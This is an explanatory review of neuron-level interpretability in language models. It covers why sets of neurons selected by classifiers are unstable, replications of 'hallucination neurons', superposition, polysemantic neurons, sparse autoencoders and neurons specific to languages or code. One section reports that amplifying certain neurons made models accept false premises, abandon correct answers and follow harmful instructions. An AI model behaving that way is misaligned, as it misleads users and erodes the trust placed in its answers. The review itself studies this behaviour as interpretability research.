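A selected set of neurons can predict a behaviour, and ablating it can do more damage than ablating random sets, even when other sets would do the same. *One Mind, Many Tongues* (2024), for example, describes *degenerate knowledge neurons* as separate subsets of neurons that can each express the same fact. Any set that predicts well is enough for monitoring a model, but removing a capability requires finding every set that can supply it. Random controls seldom reveal the alternatives, because a random draw is unlikely to include them.

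### Two neurons a classifier cannot tell apart

The activations of many neurons rise and fall together. Suppose neurons 1 and 2 have equal activations on every prompt, and a researcher trains a classifier on them to predict whether the model's answer is wrong. The classifier computes $w_1a_1 + w_2a_2 = (w_1 + w_2)a_1$, so the two weights affect its predictions only through their sum.

To get a small set out of many neurons, researchers often train the classifier with an L1 penalty, which adds the absolute sizes of the weights to the error. This pushes most weights to exactly zero, and the researchers select the neurons whose weights are not zero. An L2 penalty adds the squared weights instead, which makes weights small but rarely zero. If the best total weight is 2, the penalties are:

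| $w_1$ | $w_2$ | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The L2 penalty is smallest for an equal split, while the L1 penalty is the same for all three weightings, so a tiny difference decides which neuron the L1 classifier selects. If neuron 2 fits slightly better on a handful of prompts, it may get all the weight, and another sample of prompts could reverse the choice. If neuron 2's activations are always 1 percent larger, a weight of 1.98 on it gives the same predictions with a smaller penalty. The classifier will then select neuron 2 every time, although neuron 1 predicts just as well, so a stable selection can still be arbitrary.

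Two neurons that are interchangeable for prediction may still differ in their effects, because equal activations can multiply different output vectors. If both neurons write the same helpful vector, ablating either does the same damage. If only one neuron's vector affects the answer, only ablating that neuron will do damage, even though a classifier could predict equally well from either.

### The claim about hallucination neurons

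Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for neurons associated with hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. They asked six models questions from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge dataset, ten times each. For each model they kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always got wrong. They then scored each neuron by its share of the layer's output $o$:

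$$\text{contribution}_i = \frac{|a_i|\,\lVert v_i \rVert}{\lVert o \rVert}$$

They trained an L1-regularised classifier to separate the answer tokens of wrong responses from all other tokens, and kept the neurons with positive weights. In Gemma 3 4B, this left roughly 35 neurons, about 0.01 percent of those in the feedforward layers.

A classifier restricted to these neurons recognised wrong TriviaQA answers with 76.9 percent accuracy, compared with 62.0 percent for one restricted to the same number of random neurons. Though trained only on TriviaQA, it also beat the random neurons by 11 points on NQ-Open (questions people typed into a search engine) and by 15 on BioASQ (biomedical questions). When Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3, larger factors generally made models more likely to accept false premises, adopt misleading information, abandon correct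 answers when challenged and follow harmful instructions. They conclude that the neurons promote "over-compliance", a tendency to put satisfying a request ahead of truth or safety.

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, point out that the earlier work tested whether the classifier transfers to other datasets, but not whether selecting neurons on those datasets finds the same ones. They repeated the selection on all three datasets in Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of it, using a stricter rule for labelling responses, and then applied five checks.

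Cavus and colleagues replicated the neurons' predictive value. They measured it with AUROC, the probability that the classifier scores a random wrong answer above a random right one, which is 0.5 for guessing. In Gemma, AUROC was 0.81 on TriviaQA, 0.97 on BioASQ and 0.63 on NQ-Open, with only four to nine neurons selected per dataset. They say that this exceeds the original result on TriviaQA and BioASQ, but they compare AUROC's distance from 0.5 with a gain in accuracy over random neurons, which is a different quantity. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on right and wrong answers, allows a closer comparison. Their TriviaQA classifier reached 71 percent on TriviaQA, 78 on BioASQ and 65 on NQ-Open, while the original reached 77, 71 and 71, so the two are about equally good.

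### Correlation, resampling and a second classifier

Three of the checks need only the recorded activations. The table gives the results for Gemma 3 4B. The TriviaQA column comes from a separate run that selected ten neurons.

| Check | Warning level | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected neurons that correlate above 0.7 with an unselected neuron | More than 30% | 7 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
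| Average Jaccard index between sets selected on resampled data | Below 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Share of the set that also ranks highest in an L2 classifier | Below 50% | 10% | 25% | 0% |

Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had a close partner outside the set. But a correlation of 0.7 means that one neuron accounts for only about half of the variance in the other (0.7² = 0.49), so a partner at that level may be a poor substitute. The check also needs a baseline, because if most randomly chosen neurons have such a partner too, the figure reflects the layer more than the selection.

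The resampling check repeats the selection on new training sets of the original size, drawn with replacement, each of which leaves out about 37 percent of the original examples. Cavus and colleagues used five resamples, so the averages are imprecise, but they are still far above the index of about 0.00001 expected by chance for two random sets of ten neurons. The procedure evidently responds to something real, but it does not consistently select the same neurons.

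Other studies of classifier-selected neurons have had mixed results. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, applied a similar method to five models and six subject areas. When they retrained each classifier with different random seeds, the average index between the selected sets of neurons was 0.47. *NeST* (2026), by contrast, reports that the neurons selected for recognising harmful requests stayed largely the same when the seed or dataset changed. It attributes most of the remaining variation to borderline or redundant neurons.

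An unstable selection can mean that many neurons are interchangeable or that there is nothing to find. In the first case, ablating the whole correlated group should still do damage. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) suggests the second for one image model, in which repeated selections of attention heads disagreed and intervening on the heads had no effect.

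As in the two-neuron example, an L2 classifier divides weight among correlated neurons, so a neuron that predicts well can rank low if fifty others are closely correlated with it. Disagreement between the classifiers therefore comes largely from the correlations that the first check measures, so failing both checks does not give two independent findings.

A more direct test is to set the selected neurons aside, train a new classifier on the rest and see whether it predicts worse. Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Readable but Not Controllable*, comparing selected and random neurons in one layer of each of four models answering medical questions. Selected neurons predicted hallucinations better only in small sets, mainly below about 50 neurons. At around 300, random neurons did as well. Ranking neurons by gate value or by contribution gave almost the same AUROC,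 although the two top-50 lists barely overlapped (Jaccard index 0.01 to 0.04).

These results probably overstate how interchangeable the neurons are. Vankadaru and colleagues pooled four datasets with very different error rates. BioMistral-7B was wrong on 57 percent of the questions in one dataset and 4.5 percent in another, so a classifier could do well just by recognising the dataset. For this model, AUROC was 0.81 on the pooled data but 0.66 when they trained and tested the classifier on only the harder of those two datasets. A few hundred random neurons may be enough to distinguish exam questions from research abstracts but not to detect a wrong answer.

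### Does the selected set beat a control?

For the fourth check, Cavus and colleagues zeroed or doubled the selected neurons' activations and compared the results with those for random neurons from the same layers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and dataset | Intact | Selected set zeroed | Selected set doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 49.6 | 47.2 | 49.0 | 48.2 |
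| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 48.6 | 47.7 | 46.7 | 50.4 |

Zeroing the selected set lowered Gemma's accuracy by 2.4 points. Cavus and colleagues describe this as a significant effect beyond the random baseline, but their significance test compares the zeroed model with the intact one. Intervening on random neurons also lowered accuracy, by 1.4 points, and they did not test the remaining 1.0-point difference. In MedGemma, intervening on random neurons changed accuracy by 1.8 points, twice as much as zeroing the selected set did, though in the opposite direction.

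The fall in accuracy is also surprising, because zeroing these neurons should raise accuracy if they cause wrong answers. Accuracy may have fallen because the scoring rule counts refusals as wrong, and a less compliant model may refuse more often. Counting refusals separately would test this explanation. The experiment measured correctness rather than compliance, so it neither confirms nor refutes the effects that Gao and colleagues reported on false premises and harmful instructions.

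Other attempts to reduce factual errors through such neurons have also failed. Vaddi and Vaddi zeroed them in three models, and the hallucination rate changed by a statistically insignificant 0.19 percentage points. Vankadaru and colleagues found no significant advantage over controls in any of 16 combinations of model and dataset, although some of these had too few wrong answers for a sensitive test.

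Cavus and colleagues propose a stronger control, not yet run, that would directly test whether another set could have served as well. They would choose control neurons that correlate highly with the selected ones. If ablating these did equal damage, the selected set would still count as necessary under the usual comparison with random neurons, but it would not be unique. Ablating both groups together would also show whether either had been compensating for the other.

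### Other datasets and models

The fifth check is to repeat the selection on other data and in related models. In Gemma, the TriviaQA set shared four neurons with the BioASQ set (an index of 0.29) and one with the NQ-Open set. The BioASQ and NQ-Open sets shared none. Three neurons from Gemma's TriviaQA set were also in MedGemma's BioASQ set. This comparison makes sense only because one model derives from the other and their neurons correspond.

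The two sets share four neurons, whereas random sets of the same sizes would share about 0.0002 on average. But chance is a weak baseline, because any neuron that makes large contributions whenever the model states an answer could be in both sets without having anything to do with errors. Selecting neurons for an unrelated property of the same answers, such as their length, would give a more demanding baseline.

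A classifier trained on NQ-Open reached an AUROC of 0.81 on BioASQ, even though the sets of neurons selected on the two datasets did not overlap. The two sets apparently carry related information, which is good evidence that neither is the only source of it.

Transfer was much worse between more varied subjects, which included law, financial sentiment and faults in code. Vaddi and Vaddi found an average AUROC of 0.78 within a subject and 0.56 between subjects. They infer that hallucination involves different neurons in different domains, but the answer format may also contribute. Several of these tasks have only two or three possible answers, and if a model's mistakes mostly favour one of them, a classifier can learn to recognise that answer instead of the mistake. This could explain why one classifier trained on code scored 0.21 on moral questions, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

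### The number of neurons and the wording of prompts

A conclusion can also depend on where the researcher cuts off the ranking. *RACE* ranks neurons by how strongly and consistently their contributions point in the direction of the layer's total output. It then skips neurons that also rank highly on Wikipedia text. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-4B on two programming benchmarks after zeroing different shares of the feedforward neurons in every layer.

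| Share zeroed | MBPP+ (used for selection) | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 83.5% |
| 0.10% | 75.9% | 82.9% |
| 0.25% | 64.3% | 75.6% |
| 0.50% | 59.3% | 40.2% |
| 0.75% | 33.9% | 23.2% |
| 1.00% | 3.2% | 1.2% |

Accuracy falls at every step, so there is no obvious point at which the programming neurons end. A researcher would see almost no effect on HumanEval+ if they tested only 0.10 percent, but a collapse if they tested only 1 percent.

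The choice of score also matters. With the same filter, zeroing the 1 percent of neurons with the highest mean activation lowered accuracy to 11.4 percent on MBPP+ and 12.2 percent on HumanEval+, while accuracy on the maths benchmark MATH-500 fell only from 94.4 to 88.7 percent. Comparing the two lists of neurons would show whether both scores select the same set or different sets whose removal does similar damage. A third score, which divides a neuron's average contribution in the output's direction by its standard deviation, selected neurons whose removal did not lower accuracy on either programming benchmark. The choice of tokens also made a large difference. When the researchers scored neurons only on the first generated token of each answer, zeroing the selected 1 percent left MBPP+ accuracy at 70.4 percent.

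To test sensitivity to wording, a researcher can paraphrase every prompt, repeat the selection and compare the sets. Selections can vary even if the wording stays the same, so the researcher also needs to measure that variation as a baseline. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) ranked neurons by attribution in single cases of a model repeating itself. In one model, the top-100 lists overlapped by about 0.10 between cases from the same prompt and 0.08 between cases from different prompts. In another, the overlaps were 0.21 and 0.20. A comparison of different prompts alone would have made the prompts seem responsible for the variation, although the lists varied almost as much within a single prompt. The low overlap that Huang and colleagues found between rewordings of a fact may likewise not be due to the wording.

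Averaging over many prompts reduces the problem. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied circuits of connected components selected by average attribution scores. Across three models, the index averaged 0.80 between circuits from paraphrased datasets and 0.56 between circuits from resampled ones. Circuits are not neuron sets, but the result suggests that a set can change little when the prompts are paraphrased and still depend on which examples the researcher used.

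### Thresholds, and what carries over to a simple ranking

Cavus and colleagues call their warning levels "empirical guidelines", and no theory supports 0.7 or 50 percent in particular. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest an index of 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. Any given threshold is harder to meet with smaller sets. If two sets differ in one member, their index is 7/9 (0.78) for sets of eight neurons and 3/5 (0.6) for sets of four, so only the larger sets pass at 0.7. The index is more informative when reported next to a reference value. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) does this for circuits, with an instability score of 0.27 for selected circuits and 0.42 for random circuits of the same size.

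The hallucination neurons come from a classifier trained on contributions, so some checks must be adapted for neurons ranked by activation magnitude. A ranking scores each neuron separately and doesn't drop one because another carries the same information, so two nearly identical neurons will usually both be selected unless the cut-off falls between them. The correlation check is still useful because a ranking by raw magnitude can omit an exact substitute that has smaller activations but a longer output vector.

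Resampling, random controls and comparisons across datasets work the same way for a ranking. Comparing L1 and L2 classifiers has no direct equivalent, but a researcher can compare two reasonable scores, such as magnitude and contribution. Researchers should interpret high stability cautiously when they rank by raw magnitude, because neurons that activate strongly on every task, like Ji and colleagues' keystone neurons, make a selection stable without making it specific to the task.

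The checklist below matches each failure with the claim it undermines.

| If this happens | This claim fails or needs more evidence | This claim can still hold |
|---|---|---|
| Equally many random neurons predict the behaviour as well | The selected neurons are especially informative | The model's activations contain information about the behaviour |
| Ablating matched random sets does as much damage | The set is necessary | The set predicts the behaviour |
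| Correlated, unselected neurons predict as well or do as much damage when ablated | This is the only such set | The set predicts the behaviour or is necessary |
| Resampling the prompts changes the set | These particular neurons matter | A wider group of neurons matters |
| Paraphrasing changes the set more than resampling does | The set serves the capability, whatever the wording | The set responds to this wording |
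| Two reasonable scores select different neurons | A high rank means that a neuron is important | Each set may still pass an ablation test |
| Other datasets for the same capability yield different sets | One set serves the capability in general | The set matters on its own dataset |
| The result depends on the fraction selected | The capability occupies a set of a definite size | Neurons near the top of the ranking matter more |

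## When one neuron serves several functions

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. They do not fit the assumption behind scoring and ablating neurons one by one, which is that each neuron either belongs to a capability or does not. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists a last-layer neuron in Llama 3.1 8B with two very different automatically generated descriptions. Its positive activations go with words like "There" and "Here", and its negative ones with the letter G in text about train stations.

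### More features than neurons

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known explanation. It describes a network as representing features, which are properties of the input such as "this text is in French". Each feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of activation across the neurons. A layer with $n$ neurons has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but for far more that are almost at right angles. In superposition, a network uses these overlapping directions to represent more features than it has neurons.

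When a neuron serves several features, they interfere with each other, so the presence of one makes others look slightly present too. If features are rare, they seldom occur together, and an activation function like ReLU can remove most of the small false signals. Elhage and colleagues tested this on small networks with artificial data, where they could set how often each feature occurred. One network had 40 neurons and had to compute the absolute values of 100 features. When each feature was present in 30 percent of the examples, every neuron handled a single feature. At 10 percent a few neurons were slightly polysemantic, and at 0.1 percent all of them were highly polysemantic.

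Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Polysemantic neurons also don't prove superposition, a distinction the post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* makes in its title. For example, if two neurons represent two features along the directions $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, each neuron responds to both features, even though there are no more features than neurons.

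### Three features in two neurons

One of the networks that Elhage and colleagues trained had ten features and five neurons. When each feature occurred in roughly 20 to 50 percent of the examples, three neurons represented one feature each, and the other two neurons shared three features. A simplified version of that pair shows what sharing does to activation scores. Let $c$, $p$ and $f$ be 1 if a token involves calculation, programming or French, and 0 otherwise. The two activations are

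$$a_1 = \text{ReLU}(c + p - f), \qquad a_2 = \text{ReLU}(c - p + f)$$

and the next step of the network recovers the features from them:

$$\hat{c} = \text{ReLU}(a_1 + a_2 - 1), \qquad \hat{p} = \text{ReLU}(a_1 - a_2), \qquad \hat{f} = \text{ReLU}(a_2 - a_1)$$

| Features present | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 1 | 1 | Calculation |
| Programming | 1 | 0 | Programming |
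| French | 0 | 1 | French |
| Programming and French | 0 | 0 | None |

The network recovers every feature that occurs alone. It fails on a French comment in a program, where two features occur together, but this has little effect if such comments are rare.

Now suppose a researcher records both neurons on two tasks. In the first, 30 percent of the tokens involve calculation and the rest involve none of the three features. In the second, 30 percent involve programming, another 30 percent involve French, and no token involves both. On both tasks, each neuron has an activation of 1 on 30 percent of tokens and 0 on the rest, for a mean of 0.3. Any score computed from one neuron at a time is therefore the same for both tasks, even though they have no feature in common.

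Only the combination of the two neurons distinguishes the tasks. Both neurons are active on the same tokens in the first task and on different tokens in the second. A classifier that uses both activations could therefore identify all three features, although neither neuron is dedicated to any of them.

Ablation gives a more accurate picture, but it can still mislead. Setting neuron 1 to zero stops the network from detecting programming. It also makes the network misidentify calculation as French, because calculation now produces $(0, 1)$, the pattern for French. A test on calculation alone would miss the effect on programming, and part of the damage it measured would come from the false French signal rather than the loss of the calculation signal.

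Which features share neurons also matters for localisation. In other small networks, Elhage and colleagues found that features which tend to occur together were represented at right angles where possible, while features that never occur together were represented in opposite directions. Those networks had no activation function in the hidden layer to tie directions to neurons, so the result may not apply to feedforward layers. If it does, unrelated capabilities would be good candidates for sharing neurons, because a model seldom uses both at once. This is a reason to doubt Armstrong and colleagues' suggestion that their neuron sets for languages and code hardly overlap because the training texts hardly mix.

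### What the strongest activations leave out

Geva and colleagues interpreted neurons by examining the texts that activated them most strongly. In some of Elhage and colleagues' networks, this method would have revealed only part of what a neuron did. Many neurons had a large input weight for one feature and smaller weights for others, so their strongest activations nearly all came from the main feature, while their weaker activations came from a mix of features.

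Weak activations can matter as much as strong ones. In one arrangement that appeared in the absolute-value networks, a neuron has an input weight of 2 for one feature and −0.5 for another, with output weights of 0.5 and 2. If the first feature has the value 1, the activation is 2 and the neuron adds $2 \times 0.5 = 1$ to the first output. If the second has the value −1, the activation is 0.5 and the neuron adds $0.5 \times 2 = 1$ to the second. It activates four times as strongly for the first feature but contributes equally to both answers. (The first feature also adds an unwanted 4 to the second output, which another neuron suppresses.)

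*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) gave an early demonstration in a real language model, BERT, an older model that represents whole sentences. Among questions from Quora, the sentences that most activated one unit were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages they described dated historical events, and in novels they described people taking objects out of pockets and bags. Anyone who used only one of these collections would have found a clear but misleading pattern.

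Bolukbasi and colleagues had two people look for patterns in the ten sentences with the strongest activation for each of 25 units and 33 random directions. Both people found a pattern for 80 percent of the units and 82 percent of the random directions, compared with 14 percent of randomly drawn groups of sentences. Finding a pattern is therefore poor evidence that a unit has a special role. Across four collections of sentences, the units had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each.

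These units were entries of BERT's final-layer vector, not feedforward neurons, and the study compared collections of text rather than strong and weak activations. But in 62 percent of the comparisons between collections, the ten highest activations in one collection were all higher than the ten highest in the other. Someone who pooled the texts and looked at the top ten would often have seen only texts from the collection with the highest values.

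One study of image models judged 31 percent of neurons polysemantic from their highest activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) later inspected 128 neurons over their whole range of activations and put the figure at about 85 percent. Some increase was inevitable, because each additional range is another chance to find an unrelated concept.

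*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a method for language models, tries to list a neuron's meanings separately. One language model writes a deliberately broad description of the texts that activate a neuron most. Another splits the description into simple conditions, and a clustering step groups conditions that mean nearly the same thing. The method then rewrites each group's explanation several times, checking how well it predicts the neuron's real activations.

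This procedure found 2.2 to 2.5 meanings per neuron in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, and 4.5 to 5.5 in Llama-3.1-8B. These counts are rough because they depend on how finely the method splits and groups the conditions. They could also be too low, because the method starts from strong activations and would miss meanings that appear only at weaker ones. The rewritten explanations correlated with real activations at between 0.39 and 0.66, depending on the model and layer, so even several explanations per neuron leave much of its behaviour unexplained.

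Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neurons Speak in Ranges* that how strongly a neuron activates can help separate its meanings. They studied entries of the model's hidden vectors and found that each entry's values for a given concept tended to cluster around that concept's average. For example, one entry in Llama-3.2-3B is mainly associated with science and technology news. Articles that produced values near its average for that topic were about computer chips, while those that produced values near the top of the range mixed technology with business.

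Intervening only on values within a concept's typical range did less damage to other concepts than switching off the whole neuron. The difference was up to 25 percentage points, and up to 14 in Llama. This works only if the ranges are distinct, and in early layers they overlapped substantially. In the toy layer above, no range could separate calculation from programming in neuron 1, because its activation is 1 for both.

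### When an average hides the decisive tokens

Averaging gives low scores to neurons that activate on few tokens. When such a neuron has several functions, averaging can also link it to the wrong task. Suppose a neuron helps with carrying in addition, activating at 6 on one in 50 maths tokens, and also responds to quotation marks, activating at 2 on one in 10 story tokens. If it is otherwise inactive, its mean activation is 0.12 on maths and 0.20 on stories. It would look like a story neuron by both mean activation and share, even if its few maths activations determine whether the model gets the sum right.

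Arora and colleagues scored each neuron separately at each token position, which avoids diluting its effect by averaging over the whole sentence. They used sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the model must next choose between "have" and "has". The highest-scoring neuron, in one of the last layers, scored 0.516 on "cars", just before the verb, and was not among the top neurons listed for "secretaries" or "near". A middle-layer neuron had its highest score, 0.151, on "secretaries", the word that determines the verb. These scores estimate effects rather than activations, but averaging would dilute activations too.

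### Replacing neurons with learned features

If features are directions rather than neurons, one solution is to find those directions. Sparse autoencoders attempt this by learning to reconstruct a vector of activations from a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that many of these features are substantially less mixed than neurons, and that some influence the model's behaviour.

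In *Task-Specific Data Selection for Instruction Tuning via Monosemantic Neuronal Activations*, Ma, Shang and colleagues (2025) present MoNA, a method that selects training data by comparing the autoencoder features that different instructions activate. They plotted activations for 100 maths and 100 code samples, using the 100 units that varied most. Many of the original units were active on both tasks, especially those with the highest peaks, while the autoencoder's features showed clearly different patterns for each task.

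The plot supports the idea that tasks can look more alike in the original units than in learned features. But Ma and colleagues do not quantify the overlap, and their "neurons" are entries of a layer's output vector, not feedforward neurons. They also did not ablate the features, so the separation shows at most that the features are selective.

The features were useful for choosing training data. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 55.75 on five benchmarks after training on the 5 percent of a large dataset that MoNA selected, compared with 52.69 for a random 5 percent. But a method that only compares short sequences of words reached 54.74, so most of the gain did not require looking inside the model.

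Learned features also have known weaknesses. An autoencoder reconstructs activations imperfectly, which leaves an error that no feature explains. One concept may split into several narrower features. A general feature may also fail to activate where a more specific one has absorbed its role. For example, a feature for animals might stay inactive on the word "dog" because a separate dog feature covers it. Researchers must train an autoencoder for each model they study, and two autoencoders for the same model can divide its activations differently.

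### Keeping the neurons and changing the score

Arora and colleagues argue that researchers gave up on neurons too early. They compared neurons with autoencoder features on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, using four sentence types. For each type, they ranked the neurons and features on 300 pairs of sentences that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural, then tested the top-ranked ones on 40 other pairs. They measured performance by how strongly the model favoured the correct verb form over the wrong one.

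Their first test keeps the selected set and replaces every other unit of the same kind with its average activation. The result, called faithfulness, is

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{lead with only the set kept} - \text{lead with all units replaced}}{\text{lead in the intact model} - \text{lead with all units replaced}}$$

The other test, completeness, uses the same formula but replaces the selected set and keeps the rest. An ideal set has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. For example, the lead might be 4 in the intact model and 0 with all units replaced. If it is 3.8 with only the set kept and 0.2 with only the set replaced, faithfulness is 0.95 and completeness is 0.05.

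The neuron ranking used RelP, which works like attribution patching but takes the gradient from a simplified version of the model. In this version, the attention weights, the normalisation and the nonlinear part of the activation function stay fixed at their values for that prompt. A gated layer still multiplies two values that both depend on the input, which would count each contribution twice, so RelP halves the gradient there. RelP needs one backward pass, while the integrated gradients in the comparison needed ten.

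About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, roughly as few as with autoencoder features. The same neuron at two token positions counts as two neurons in this total. The attention sublayers also kept running, so the neurons did not perform the task alone.

Two changes produced this result. Earlier comparisons had treated the entries of the feedforward layer's output vector as "neurons". Using the activations of the feedforward neurons themselves made the necessary sets about 100 times smaller. Replacing integrated gradients with RelP then closed the remaining gap with autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues add that Ameisen and colleagues, who developed another kind of learned feature, had compared it only with neurons chosen by activation. Some of the evidence against neurons may therefore reflect the weakness of activation as a score for choosing them.

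They also traced how the chat version of the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. RelP gave high scores to 257 neurons. The researchers picked 23 of these with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 similar questions, scaling a single "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

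The sample of 23 neurons is hand-picked, so it gives little evidence of how readable the other 234 are. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive set is still too large for a person to interpret easily. The main test also involves only a choice between two verb forms, which is much narrower than a capability like summarising.

The result also does not show that the selected neurons have only one meaning. The neuron for "There" and the letter G is also on the list for verb forms. Another neuron on the list responds to English plural subjects when its activation is negative and, less cleanly, to Spanish and Portuguese verb forms when it is positive. RelP can find such neurons because it scores them only by what they do on the prompts being tested.

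### Which failures come from the unit

The two sides address different problems. A better score can show that a highly active neuron has no effect on an answer, but it cannot separate the two functions of a neuron that serves two capabilities. In the toy layer, any accurate score will assign neuron 1 to both calculation and programming.

| Problem | Scoring neurons by effect | Using learned features |
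|---|---|---|
| A unit is highly active but does not affect the answer | Solves it, if the estimate is accurate | Does not solve it, since a feature can also be active without effect |
| A unit matters on a few tokens but has a low average | Solves it, if each token has its own score | Does not solve it if the researcher averages the features too |
| One neuron serves two capabilities | Does not solve it | Can solve it, if the autoencoder separates them |
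| A unit responds to digits rather than calculation | May not solve it, if removing digits also harms calculation | Does not solve it without control prompts |

A researcher who finds that two capabilities share neurons can score those neurons by how much ablating them affects each task before analysing learned features instead. If the overlap disappears, the shared neurons were probably active on both tasks but important for at most one. If it remains, the capabilities may share a mechanism, or they may use the same neurons for different mechanisms. Learned features can help distinguish these cases if the researcher ablates them too.

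A third option is to train models whose neurons each serve fewer functions. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* does this by forcing most of a model's weights to zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. The neurons involved in simple tasks then often correspond to natural concepts. But sparser weights make the models less capable, and the method cannot separate the functions of neurons in a model already trained in the usual way.

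## Whether languages, code and school subjects have neurons of their own

Researchers can readily look for separate neurons for broad categories of text, such as Chinese and English or biology and history, because labelled text is plentiful and the same procedure works for every category. Studies of languages and code have found sets of neurons whose removal mainly harms the model's performance on the category they were selected for. The evidence for school subjects is much weaker. Both findings depend partly on how researchers score the neurons and measure the damage.

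### Early attempts to remove one capability

In *Dissecting Language Models*, Pochinkov and Schoots (2024) tried to delete a model's coding ability. They divided each feedforward neuron's mean activation magnitude on code by its mean on general text, zeroed the 2 percent of neurons with the highest ratio, and repeated the procedure on the damaged model. When OPT-6.7B had lost about 80 percent of its accuracy at predicting code, it had lost 20 percent on general text. Python was harder to separate from other code than code was from general text. With only two datasets, a neuron with ratio $r$ has a share of $r/(1+r)$, so the ratio ranks neurons in the same order as the share.

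*Does Large Language Model Contain Task-Specific Neurons?* (Song, He and colleagues, 2024) used gradients to look for neurons specific to eight tasks, including sentiment analysis and question answering. Suppressing 5 percent of the neurons in Llama-2-7B-chat lowered average accuracy on the target task from 56.8 to 13.8 percent. It also lowered average accuracy on the other seven tasks to 26.8 percent, while suppressing random neurons left both averages above 54 percent. The target task clearly depended on these neurons, but the other tasks also depended heavily on them. Some of the damaged model's answers were fluent text unrelated to the question, so part of the loss may have come from the model no longer following the task format.

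### Two ways of dividing the same neurons

Armstrong and colleagues applied the same activation score to two sets of categories in the same three models. The first set groups exam questions into quantitative subjects, biomedicine, humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. The second consists of English, code, Spanish and Chinese. Within each set, they computed every neuron's share for each category, which is the fraction of the neuron's total activation magnitude that falls on that category.

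A neuron reaches the threshold of 0.60 when it is at least 4.5 times as active on one category as on the average of the other three. About 1 percent of neurons reached it for a language or code, and none did for a school subject.

They then zeroed the 2 percent of neurons with the highest share for each language or for code, and compared this with zeroing a random set of equal size. The table shows how much more the loss increased, in nats, than it did with the random set.

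| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward neurons | 250,880 | 229,376 | 458,752 |
| Neurons with a share above 0.60 for a school subject | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neurons with a share above 0.60 for a language or code | 1.14% | 0.65% | 0.84% |
| Average rise in loss on the set's own category | 1.82 | 2.19 | 3.37 |
| Average rise in loss on the other categories | −0.012 | −0.060 | 0.006 |

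A nat is the unit of loss when loss is calculated with natural logarithms. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of $p$, its loss on that token is $-\ln p$, which is 0.69 nats for a probability of 0.5 and 2.30 for 0.1. When average loss rises by 1 nat, the probability of the correct token typically falls by a factor of $e$, or about 2.7. A rise of 1.82 nats therefore reduces the probability to about a sixth of its earlier value, and a rise of 3.37 to about one twenty-ninth.

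This is strong evidence of separability as measured by loss. The paper also reports ratios of own damage to other damage, from 37 to more than 500, but these mean little because the divisor is so close to zero. The absolute differences are more informative.

The effect varies widely between languages. In Mistral-7B, zeroing the Chinese set raised loss on Chinese by 8.58 nats, while zeroing the other three sets raised loss on their own languages by an average of 1.63. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the sets matter more in larger models. But Mistral's average without Chinese is lower than Qwen's average with Chinese included. The three models also come from different families, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of size.

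Uniform guessing among Mistral's 32,768 tokens would give a loss of 10.4 nats, so the damaged model probably predicts Chinese about as badly as if it were guessing. It might still understand a Chinese passage, though, and only be unable to write one, because the Spanish and Chinese neurons lie mostly in the final layers, where a neuron can directly raise the scores of Spanish or Chinese tokens. Asking the model questions about Chinese texts and letting it answer in English would test this.

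It is also unclear how much of the damage comes from the first 2 percent of neurons. The paper's introduction says they cause about 94 percent of the largest loss observed, but its results section gives an average of 72 percent. For Chinese in Mistral, loss levels off at a rise of 9.03 nats when 5 percent of the neurons are zeroed, and the first 2 percent cause 95 percent of that rise. The 94 percent figure may therefore describe the most concentrated cases. If 72 percent is the correct average, neurons further down the ranking cause a substantial part of the effect.

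### Code neurons and word problems

Armstrong and colleagues also tested the ablated models on 150 problems from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems written in ordinary English. The table shows the percentage solved.

| Neurons zeroed | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 37.3 | 40.7 |
| Random | 36.0 | 29.3 | 34.0 |
| English | 37.3 | 16.0 | 32.0 |
| Code | 18.7 | 5.3 | 18.0 |
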